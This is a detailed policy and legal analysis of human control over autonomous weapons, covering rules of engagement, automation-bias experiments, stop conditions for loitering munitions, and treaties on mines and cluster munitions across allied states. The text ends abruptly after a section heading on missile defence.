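The British campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and no treaty defines it. Deveraux takes it to mean human involvement throughout the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The strictest supporters want a person to approve every attack, but the Dutch government considers human control in the planning beforehand to be enough. The British government told the House of Lords, in a reply quoted by Computer Weekly, that context-appropriate human involvement is the way to exercise "meaningful human control", and that officials must consider such control at every stage of a system's life.

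The United States rejects the phrase mainly because "control" suggests that a person directly operates the weapon. Nobody steers a homing missile after launch, yet it may hit its target more reliably than a shell that a crew aimed by hand. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, argues that direct control over every part of an engagement "would be impractical" and would burden troops in combat. Work considers it enough that the weapon's use is part of a sequence of actions tied to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

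American diplomats have added that an operator can control every shot without exercising judgment, for example by pressing "approve" whenever a screen flashes.

Defenders of the phrase can accept that last point, since it is the reason for the word "meaningful". Few of them want a person to steer every missile, and many would be satisfied with limits on targets, area and time. They think "judgment" leaves out the connection between a person's decision and the weapon's later behaviour. A commander may judge wisely and have no way to act on that judgment twenty minutes later, when a bus appears. They can also object that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so if the right level of human judgment varies with the function, it might be none for selecting targets.

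The United States and supporters of meaningful human control would treat many weapons alike. In 2018 the American delegation at the UN gave the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, which it compared to artillery fire on the same ground. Most supporters of meaningful human control could accept such a weapon, at least if its flight were short and the compound held no civilians. They would disagree with Washington about a weapon that roams for hours, because the judgment made at launch, however careful, would be out of date.

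Delegates at the UN talks have called both the American phrase and the campaigners' phrase "too vague, subjective and unclear". Russia said in 2024 that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and leads to politicised debate. The states in those talks have not agreed that the law of war requires a person to take part in selecting targets.

| Standard | Must a person approve each target? | Is a class of targets in a set area enough? | Is launch alone enough? |
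|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Only for semi-autonomous weapons, where one choice may cover a specific group | Yes, for autonomous weapons | No, because the weapon must keep to the commander's limits |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Only if the context calls for it | Yes, in some contexts | Probably not, because control before launch works through limits |
| Meaningful human control | Yes, on the strictest reading | Yes, on the British and Dutch readings | No, on any common reading |

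### How an order fills the gap

Rules of engagement turn these phrases into instructions a crew can follow. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes these rules as a way to make commanders in the field act on national policy, especially when they may be unable to reach higher authority.

Militaries nearly always keep their actual rules of engagement secret, but lawyers have published models. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists rules that any country can choose from and adapt. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces but did not write on behalf of their governments. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* serves the same purpose for both national and multinational forces.

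The Sanremo rules are a numbered menu, with blanks for details such as the area, the target or the approving officer. Commanders must assume they lack authority for anything the issued rules do not address, apart from self-defence. The menu has entries for land mines, cluster munitions and booby traps but none for autonomous weapons, so drafters would have to write one under a spare number.

Suppose a division wants to send twenty loitering munitions against rocket launchers hidden in a forest. Its staff could start from rule 30A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives in a specified area. They could add a rule allowing these munitions to select rocket launchers for themselves in that forest between four and six in the morning. A note under the rule would name the commander who "retains" it, and the rule would not take effect until that commander activated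 it.

According to Cole and colleagues, a commander may release a retained rule case by case, or for a set period, area or mission. That choice settles whether a person must approve each target, which the general standards leave open. If the division commander releases the rule case by case, a person has to approve each launcher. If the commander releases it for the forest and the two hours, the munitions may select which launchers to attack without that approval.

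Rule 31A requires visual identification of a target, which includes looking through binoculars or a periscope. In 2009 the drafters presumably had human eyes in mind, but the rule does not mention a person, so a munition with a camera and recognition software might satisfy it. Another version requires visual identification plus other evidence, such as a thermal image or an intercepted signal, and a machine might also meet that requirement. A commander who wants a human to look at the target would have to specify that in the order.

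Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that rules of engagement may eventually have to change for reasons like this. Traditional rules address the operator, but autonomous weapons may need rules specific to the weapon.

The Sanremo scheme already sets a stricter default for indirect fire, such as artillery, when nobody observes it. Crews may use observed indirect fire unless a rule forbids it, but they need a rule that allows unobserved fire. Applying the stricter default to munitions that nobody watches would be a modest step.

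### Who may approve, and when the decision moves up

Engagement authority is the power of a named rank or post to order or approve an attack. Deveraux proposes that who holds this authority for autonomous weapons should depend on the theatre and the type of weapon, as it already does for the US Army's long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A joint task force or division would control the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory. Brigades or even battalions could approve the use of less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving every decision for the defence secretary or a theatre commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that hardly anyone could use.

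Under this proposal, a legal planning process by a trained and certified staff would count as the "appropriate human judgment" needed for launch. The staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. This gives a commander much more guidance than the directive does. But it makes the launch order the last human decision, and even a very good plan cannot account for facts that arise after take-off.

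Deveraux would reduce that risk by restricting targets. The department might forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that software could confuse with civilian ones. Deveraux prefers such specific bans to a short list of permitted targets, which would be safer but make the weapons less useful.

Commanders who delegate authority must pass on its limits, which subordinates may tighten but not loosen. For example, a battalion commander who may send munitions against launchers in the forest may restrict them to its northern half, but may not add supply lorries as targets. Commanders who find a rule unclear or too narrow must ask for clarification or a change. The case for delegating is strongest where communications are least reliable, because a unit that cannot reach headquarters can act only on authority it already has.

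Expected harm to civilians can move a decision up to a higher headquarters. The law forbids excessive harm to civilians, and commanders often set a lower limit. Cole and colleagues list options that include a ban on attacks with any foreseeable civilian damage and a ban on attacks likely to injure more than a certain number of people. A force can also use such a number to decide who approves a strike, so that a brigade approves strikes below it and a higher headquarters keeps the decision on the rest. American forces have used a threshold of this kind, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value".

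Such thresholds suit a bomb better than an autonomous weapon, because planners can estimate who is inside a particular building but not who will be near a launcher that the munitions have yet to find. The staff could base the estimate on the possible launcher location where a strike would harm the most civilians, but many missions would then need approval from a higher-ranking officer. Or they could assume the forest is empty and require the munitions to refer the decision to a person if they detect signs of civilians. This is more practical, but it depends on the munitions detecting a tent under the trees.

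### Self-defence

A soldier does not normally have to ask permission to use force in self-defence. Under the Sanremo scheme, individuals and units may use force against an actual or imminent attack without waiting for a commander to authorise a rule of engagement. They may do so only when peaceful alternatives have been exhausted or would not work, and they may use no more force than the threat requires. The extra limits on civilian harm that commanders impose on planned attacks do not generally apply to self-defence. National laws vary, and some countries allow a commander to restrict the right to self-defence.

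It is hard to give that freedom to a machine because whether an attack is imminent depends on "hostile intent". Cole and colleagues list possible signs of it, including aiming a weapon, closing to firing range and tracking a ship with targeting radar, but they warn that no checklist is conclusive. Although software could detect each sign, they left the conclusion to the force's best judgment, because a nervous pilot or a lost fisherman may show several signs without meaning to attack.

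The Sanremo menu requires separate permission to use deadly force to protect property, unless losing the property would put lives in danger. An uncrewed patrol boat has no life of its own to defend, so it seems to count as property. Firing its guns to kill in its defence might therefore need express permission, even though supervised weapons that defend such boats are exempt from senior review under the American directive.

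### What should send a decision back

A commander approves an attack on certain facts, and the approval is only as good as those facts. Cole and colleagues end their model targeting checklist with a permission to attack that carries a duty to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change. For a weapon on its own, planners have to translate that duty into events that a sensor can detect. Putting the published texts together with the law of war, an order might require the weapon to consult a person if:

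- it cannot finish within the time and area that the commander intended, a case that the American directive already covers;
- people or vehicles that may be civilian enter ground that planners thought was empty;
- an object matches the target description only in part, or two sensors disagree about it;
- a person nearby seems to be wounded or surrendering;
- the only targets it can find are of a kind the order did not include;
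- it has operated without human contact for longer than the order allows.

For a weapon without a radio link, every item on this list has to become a reason to break off.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Asking a person to decide helps only if that person decides well. Researchers worry about two opposite errors: "automation bias", which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion", which is rejecting a machine's good advice.

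*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

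In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In the other rounds, participants got no advice and kept their first answer.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with the least background in AI switched after its advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge produced overconfidence. The result suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make reviewers worse, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

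The 23% includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not an error rate. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were little better than guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would yield 2.5.

A follow-up used people closer to the job. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the results were:

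| Outcome, as a share of trials | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares understate automation bias because they include the many trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

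The second row probably overstates distrust. The researchers say they counted trials in which AI advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But they counted 516 such trials for the cadets, who would have received AI advice in only roughly 524 trials if all 236 did five easier rounds each, with advice in about four of every nine rounds. The count therefore seems to cover nearly all the AI advice the cadets received, including advice that agreed with them. If so, many of those who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

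The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more solid, but the reason for it is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may help. The cadets also did better at the task during practice, getting 77% correct against 52% for the civilians, although the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers at a selective academy who had not yet served as officers.

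Both experiments probably overstate how well human review works, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first, and may then look for reasons to agree with it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best remedies for automation bias make people verify the output independently. A force could easily do this by having reviewers record what they think an object is before the screen shows the software's label.

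The tests also did not measure what happens over a long shift with a system that is nearly always right. An earlier review of research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore weaken the human check on it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, which showed that training and rank do not prevent such errors.

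People can also override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports only a narrower claim, that the system recorded the airliner as climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending. A rule that a human must always make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

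### Sixty targets an hour

How well people review targets also depends on how many they get. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran in 2026, American commanders reportedly used the system to get in minutes information that once took hours or days. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

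Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and two officers split them equally. Each officer has two minutes per target, with no breaks. That is much longer than the seven or ten seconds in the experiments, but those participants only had to tell friend from enemy. The Sanremo checklist has eleven steps, so an officer would have about eleven seconds for each. The steps include deciding whether the attack offers a definite military advantage, whether another target would put fewer civilians at risk and whether the expected harm is excessive.

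Some targets also need more than the average time. If three of an officer's 30 targets need ten minutes each, the other 27 get just over a minute each. If the force wants both officers to check every target independently, each officer has one minute per target. If a proper review of each target takes ten minutes, the force needs ten reviewers instead of two.

All 60 attacks would count as "in the loop" under American terminology, because a person selected every target. They could also satisfy the strict reading of Canada's rule. None of the three standards sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. An order could set both limits and require that any target nobody has reviewed in time stay off the list.

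Those who configure the software also decide how confident it must be before it proposes a target, and that decision may matter more than any single approval. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that flagged suspected militants in Gaza, claimed that reviewers had only seconds for each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the rules should address the rank needed to set the threshold as carefully as the rank needed to approve a strike.

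A commander under rocket fire could reasonably object to any cap on reviews, because launchers keep firing while they await review. One solution is to let the machine attack the easiest class of targets without individual approval and save the reviewers' time for the rest. Neither the American nor the British standard rules this out. It might protect civilians better than having two tired officers approve every attack, provided that testers have established how often the machine mistakes something else for a rocket launcher.

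## When a weapon must stop

Once a munition is in the air, its attack ends early only if a stop condition applies, meaning a circumstance in which it must break off, shut down or disarm itself. There are six main kinds: the permitted time runs out, the munition reaches the edge of its permitted area, it loses its radio link, the target or its surroundings change, something on board malfunctions, or a person orders it to abort.

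Someone also has to decide what the munition does after it stops, and no response is safe everywhere. A munition that breaks off one attack may look for another target. It can return to its launch site if it has enough battery left and can land safely with a live warhead. It can circle until someone sends instructions, but that uses up the battery. If it disarms its fuze and crashes, it leaves explosives and secret electronics on the ground. Self-destruction avoids leaving either behind, but over a village it may kill the people the stop condition was meant to protect.

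### The end of the permitted time or area

A weapon needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. The limit can still fail if the planners and the software start counting at different points, such as launch and arrival over the target area. An attack may also be in progress when time runs out. If the final dive takes 15 seconds, the munition must start it at least 15 seconds before the deadline. A flying drone's battery sets a second time limit that no software fault can extend, but a drone that lands beside a road to wait for a vehicle can last much longer.

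A drone can only stay within an area limit if it can measure its position. Most drones use satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or "spoof" with false signals. Inertial sensors estimate position from the drone's own movements. They are immune to jamming, but their estimates drift over time. Planners have to set the software's boundary inside the real one to allow for position errors and the space a drone needs to turn. A drone flying at 100 km/h and banking at 30 degrees turns with a radius of about 140 metres. If its position could be wrong by another 100 metres, it must start turning at least 240 metres before the edge.

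The main American stop rule is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area, and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

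The 2012 version of the directive mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of that version, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, his commentary on the revision, that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That is right, but the bounds can be very wide because the directive sets no maximum. A commander who intends a twelve-hour search over 300 kilometres of coast has set a limit. Scharre also notes that in 2012 the department promised to "ensure" that weapons met these conditions, and that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement.

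The rule ends an engagement but not necessarily the mission. A drone that stops pursuing a tank at the edge of its operating area may turn back and attack another tank inside that area. The directive leaves designers and commanders to choose whether the weapon then returns, loiters, disarms or self-destructs.

Before formal development, senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's design follows this rule. The directive does not list this check among those required before fielding, so reviewers would not expressly have to make it for a drone that a company had already developed. The drone would still have to comply, because the rule is part of the directive's general policy. For the same reason, waiving the senior review does not waive the rule.

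The revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive ordered in June 2026 could change the rules on when a weapon must stop. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter from Senator Gallego, which lists geographical limits and the ability to terminate among the present directive's safeguards. Gallego warned that significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. This requirement does not extend to notifying allies.

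### A lost link

A weapon's control station sends it a regular signal, and the weapon treats the link as lost if too many seconds pass without a valid one. If the time limit is too short, a hill that briefly blocks the radio will end the mission, but a longer limit lets the weapon fly unsupervised for longer. The weapon also has to authenticate the signal, or an enemy could imitate it.

The response to a lost signal depends on what a person had already decided. A drone whose operator has picked a target can continue to it. One that is still searching for a target might climb to regain the signal, loiter or return home. A drone that loiters inside a jammed area may never regain contact with its operator, so it also needs a time limit. One that flies straight home may lead the enemy to its launch site.

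In 2012 the US Department of Defense had an explicit rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a missile on a remotely piloted aircraft. Designers had to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon did not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still strike a tank its operator had selected, but it could not choose another tank nearby.

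The 2023 directive drops this rule and has no other rule specific to lost links. Scharre's commentary does not list the deletion among the significant changes, and the deletion may have little practical effect. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would usually need senior review anyway.

The deletion does matter for behaviour that nobody intended. The old rule governed what the design allowed, but the current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how people intend to use them. If a programmer left in a default setting that made a drone resume searching after it lost contact, that would have broken the 2012 rule. Today it would fall under the general duty to minimise failures, which the directive defines to include those caused by "communications degradation" and jamming. That duty only requires the department to reduce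 unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

An operator must also be able to reach a weapon to supervise it. In 2012 the exemption from senior review for operator-supervised weapons covered those that defended crewed platforms from on board, or installations with people in them. Scharre points out that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 exemptions also cover launchers far from the base they defend and weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, so shutting a weapon down may now depend on a network connection.

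The directive's definitions suggest that these weapons should stop when the network fails. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and jamming can cause such a failure. If a remote gun kept choosing targets after an enemy cut its link, its operator could not end the engagement. On this reading, the gun would not qualify as operator-supervised and would lose its exemption. The department does not appear to have published a ruling on this.

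### A changed target or civilians nearby

The conditions for stopping are the hardest for a machine to detect. The munition must detect when a vehicle no longer matches the target description, a bus has pulled up beside it or its crew is surrendering. It can then abandon the attack, circle and check again or, if it has already begun its dive, steer towards empty ground that planners chose beforehand.

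Software that abandons an attack when it detects civilians can miss people under a roof or trees. A diving munition's sensors may also cover less of the surroundings as it gets closer to the target. Designers can reduce the number of missed civilians by making the software more cautious, but it will then abandon more lawful attacks.

Suppose civilians are present in 50 of 1,000 attacks. If the software notices them 90% of the time, five attacks go ahead with civilians present. If it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950 attacks, it abandons 95 of them unnecessarily. A commander might accept that many abandoned attacks when the targets are lorries, but probably not when they are launchers about to fire on a city.

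The American directive has no separate rule requiring a weapon to stop when civilians appear. Senior reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". A commander could also make the absence of civilians one of the "operational constraints" on an attack. The weapon would then have to break off or request its operator's input if it could not meet that constraint. Whether such a constraint protects the passengers on the bus depends on the order and on what the sensors can detect.

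The law of war requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack only once a problem becomes apparent, and a force that isn't watching the attack can notice very little. A force should not be able to lighten this duty by cutting its link to the munition. That is a good reason to require the munition to check for some of these problems itself, or to confine it to places where civilians are very unlikely to be.

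### A malfunction

A weapon can test itself for some faults by comparing two sensors, checking that its motor and fuze respond, and using a separate timer (a "watchdog") to detect when its main program has frozen. If it finds a fault, it usually disarms the fuze and then lands, crashes or shuts down. But a fault that disables the weapon may also disable the monitor that runs these checks, so designers try to give the monitor its own power and circuits.

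In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes ran in a circle and hit it. Many later torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if they turn back towards the vessel that fired them, whatever the cause of the turn.

Software that misidentifies a target is harder to catch. A self-test would find no fault in a drone that labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle with 98% confidence. Only an independent check, such as a second sensor or a person looking at the picture, could reveal the error.

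The American policy on malfunctions is the "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the defence secretary adopted on 21 February 2020. It requires the Department of Defense to design AI that does what its makers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Directive 3000.09 applies it to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. NATO has a principle of the same name.

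The principle does not specify who or what must deactivate the weapon. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory group that drafted the principles in 2019, had proposed "human or automated" disengagement, but the department left those words out. The final wording still seems to allow either. A munition with no radio could therefore comply if it could detect its own misbehaviour and shut itself down, but a munition that misidentifies an ambulance does not detect its mistake. An automatic switch is a much weaker safeguard against that kind of error than a person who can see what the weapon is doing.

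The directive also requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" for all the weapons it covers, but it doesn't require that operators be able to use these procedures after launch. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would have gone further by requiring a means of intervention or termination.

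### An order to abort

A human order is the most flexible stop condition, because the person giving it can react to something nobody foresaw. The order works only if the munition receives it, confirms that it is genuine and still has time to carry it out. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres of an attack take 18 seconds. In that time the operator must notice the problem and send the order, and the munition must turn away.

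An operator's abort order cannot reach a drone that has lost its link, so the order alone may not keep the drone inside its search area. Suppose a drone is searching a square 4 km on each side at 100 km/h and loses its link for three minutes. It travels 5 km in that time. If it starts at one edge and flies straight across, it leaves by the opposite edge after 2 minutes and 24 seconds. If it flies straight from the centre towards an edge, it leaves after 72 seconds and is 3 km outside the square when the link returns.

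A second stop condition on board the drone solves most of the problem. If the drone has to loiter after 30 seconds without a signal, it flies about 830 metres before it begins to circle. With 140 metres allowed for the turn, it stays within about a kilometre of where it lost contact. It could still leave the square if it lost contact near the edge, so it also needs a boundary in its navigation software. If the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well as the radio link, the drone may be unable to determine its position relative to the boundary, and the timer may be the only one of these limits that still works.

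### What other allies have published

Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Japan have published less detailed stop rules than the United States. None of the five appears to have published a rule on what a weapon must do when it loses its communications link, although technical standards and classified orders may well contain one.

| Country | Closest public text | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
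| United Kingdom | JSP 936 | Project teams must constrain a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function |
| France | 2021 opinion of the ethics committee | A weapon must stay within a mission frame that includes limits of space and time |
| Germany | 2022 joint paper for the UN talks | Proposes limits on the targets, duration and area of weapons with autonomous functions |
| Australia | 2023 joint draft articles for the UN talks | Developers should consider features that limit a weapon's duration and area |
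| Japan | June 2025 guideline on research and development | The design must let an operator intervene and must include a safety mechanism |

The French text, though only advisory, sets the firmest boundary. A weapon that could leave its mission frame on its own would be a SALA, so a French designer has to make the weapon stop at the edge of the frame. But commanders can make the frame as large as they choose.

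All five countries have also endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. Its non-binding commitment on deactivation closely follows the "governable" principle and is the closest the allies have to a common rule on when a weapon must stop.

Britain, Australia and Japan have gone into slightly more detail in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which they proposed with Canada, South Korea and the United States. The draft articles propose that developers consider measures to limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, "such as the incorporation of self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms". A developer could consider a self-destruct mechanism, decide against it and still comply. Commanders would consider which precautions were feasible, which might include monitoring the weapon while it operates. The governments also stated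 that the articles would not create legal obligations or permit anyone to depart from existing ones.

The wider UN talks have moved towards firmer wording. In 2023, the Group of Governmental Experts that conducts them concluded that states should limit the targets of such weapons and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of December that year, adds that states "should" make sure that someone can switch these weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. It also says that states should confine each weapon to "a defined perimeter" and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention.

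Because the standard says "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would meet it if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight. The ten drones that Ukraine reportedly launched in 2024 might therefore have complied if they had such a mechanism. Experts reached only provisional consensus on the draft, which would become final only when they had agreed on everything. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed in September on a text that was not yet public. As JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, the November conference produced no treaty mandate, so these stop measures remain non-binding.

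### Treaties that set numbers

The policies on autonomous weapons set no maximum duration and no required success rate for stopping. Older treaties on mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions include some requirements of both kinds.

The earliest is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, on automatic contact mines at sea. It has three stop rules:

- A mine without an anchor must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
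- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The first rule is in effect a lost-link rule with a time limit, though it predates practical radio control of weapons. The second resembles an area limit. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan are all parties to the convention. It formally applies only when every state in a war has joined it, and it covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetism. The San Remo Manual of 1994, written by a group of naval lawyers, restates similar rules without limiting them to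 contact mines.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers mines on land. It sets time limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and for those that soldiers lay by hand outside a fenced, marked and guarded area. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

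If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may fail to self-destruct in the first month. The batteries must then disable at least 99 of those 100. This back-up is valuable because a battery will eventually run down even if the electronic timer jams or breaks. The limits would still be very loose for a drone that flies for forty minutes, since they allow a mine to stay active among returning civilians for weeks.

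The protocol has a tighter limit for directional mines such as the Claymore, which fires fragments in one direction. Troops may use them for up to 72 hours without fences or self-destruction if the mines are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no fixed deadline, and they need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose.

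A drone that lands and waits might come under these rules. The protocol defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground that is designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that sits by a road and explodes when its own sensor detects a lorry seems to fit that definition. If it takes off first and dives on the lorry, its maker could argue that it is not a mine. The classification also matters under the American rules. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so a drone classed as a mine would be subject to the protocol instead of the directive's time and area rule.

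The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, mainly because many fail to explode and kill civilians later. It exempts munitions that meet all of these conditions:

- they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
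- each has an electronic feature to deactivate itself.

The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS artillery shells meet these conditions. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle if they detect one. If they find nothing, they should destroy themselves. The American CBU-105 bomb works on a similar principle but carries ten submunitions, which release forty small warheads in total, so the convention bans it.

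Negotiators allowed a sensor to choose which vehicle to attack, partly on the condition that the weapon could stop itself. Unlike Amended Protocol II, the convention does not say how reliable the stopping mechanism must be.

The limit of ten might also affect swarms. A missile that released twelve explosive drones of five kilograms each could arguably count as a cluster munition, and it would contain too many submunitions for the exemption. A reusable aircraft that launched the same drones would fit the definition less easily. No public ruling appears to have settled either case.

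### Which allies the treaties bind

Amended Protocol II binds every country in the table below. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty goes further and bans all anti-personnel mines, even those that self-destruct.

| Country | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, South Korea | Never joined | Never joined |
| United Kingdom, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway | Party | Party |
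| Australia, Canada, Japan | Party | Party |
| Estonia, Latvia | Left on 27 December 2025 | Never joined |
| Lithuania | Left on 27 December 2025 | Left on 6 March 2025 |
| Finland | Left on 10 January 2026 | Never joined |
| Poland | Left on 20 February 2026 | Never joined |

The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty all border Russia and cited the threat it poses. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention.

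Withdrawal from either treaty takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

The 30- and 120-day limits now matter much more to the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty barred them from using anti-personnel mines at all, so how quickly such a mine had to destroy itself hardly mattered. They may now scatter mines that meet the limits, or lay long-lasting ones in fenced and guarded areas. A German battalion deployed in Lithuania is still bound by both bans, but the Lithuanian army is not.

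### Does halting invite jamming?

Military planners can object that if a weapon must halt whenever it loses radio contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer that may cost far less than the weapons it stops. The rule would also give the enemy a reason to jam more. The Congressional Research Service explains that one of the main reasons to want autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are degraded or denied. A strict halting rule would remove that advantage.

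The objection that an enemy could stop weapons by jamming them is sound against a rule that every weapon must halt whenever it loses its link. It is much weaker against the 2012 American rule, which let a weapon continue to a target that a person had already chosen. Suppose a division launches twenty munitions at rocket launchers in a forest. Operators have assigned twelve to particular launchers, and the other eight must search for targets. If the enemy jams the whole forest, the strict rule stops all twenty munitions, while a rule like the one from 2012 stops only the eight that are searching.

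Jamming also exposes the enemy, because a jammer gives away its position when it transmits, and some missiles already home in on jamming signals. A commander could select known jammers as targets before launch. The searching munitions could meanwhile withdraw to where the signal is clear and try again, instead of destroying themselves at the first interruption.

Enemies can exploit other stop conditions. They might put dummies dressed as civilians beside a launcher, or have soldiers pretend to surrender. But a fake surrender that leads to an attack is a war crime, while jamming is a lawful tactic that an army should expect every day. Designers therefore have more reason to make a weapon tolerate a lost link than to make it ignore apparent civilians.

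The objection still mostly applies to the eight searching munitions, because no person picked their targets. Read strictly, Canada's rule would mean giving them up. American and British policy would let a commander send them as autonomous weapons from the start, after any required approvals, and compensate for the missing radio link with a smaller area, a shorter flight and a type of target that is hard to mistake for anything civilian. An enemy who jams the radio and satellite navigation can still interfere with the area limit, so the time limit should be short enough to keep the munitions away from civilians even if they get lost.

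## Air and missile defence, where machines already fire by themselves

Several of the allies compared here have let missile defence systems fire by themselves since the 1980s. This has been much less controversial than the use of munitions that search for targets. Those munitions fly away from the people who launched them, while a missile defence system stays beside its crew and engages targets that come to it.

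### Why allies accept it

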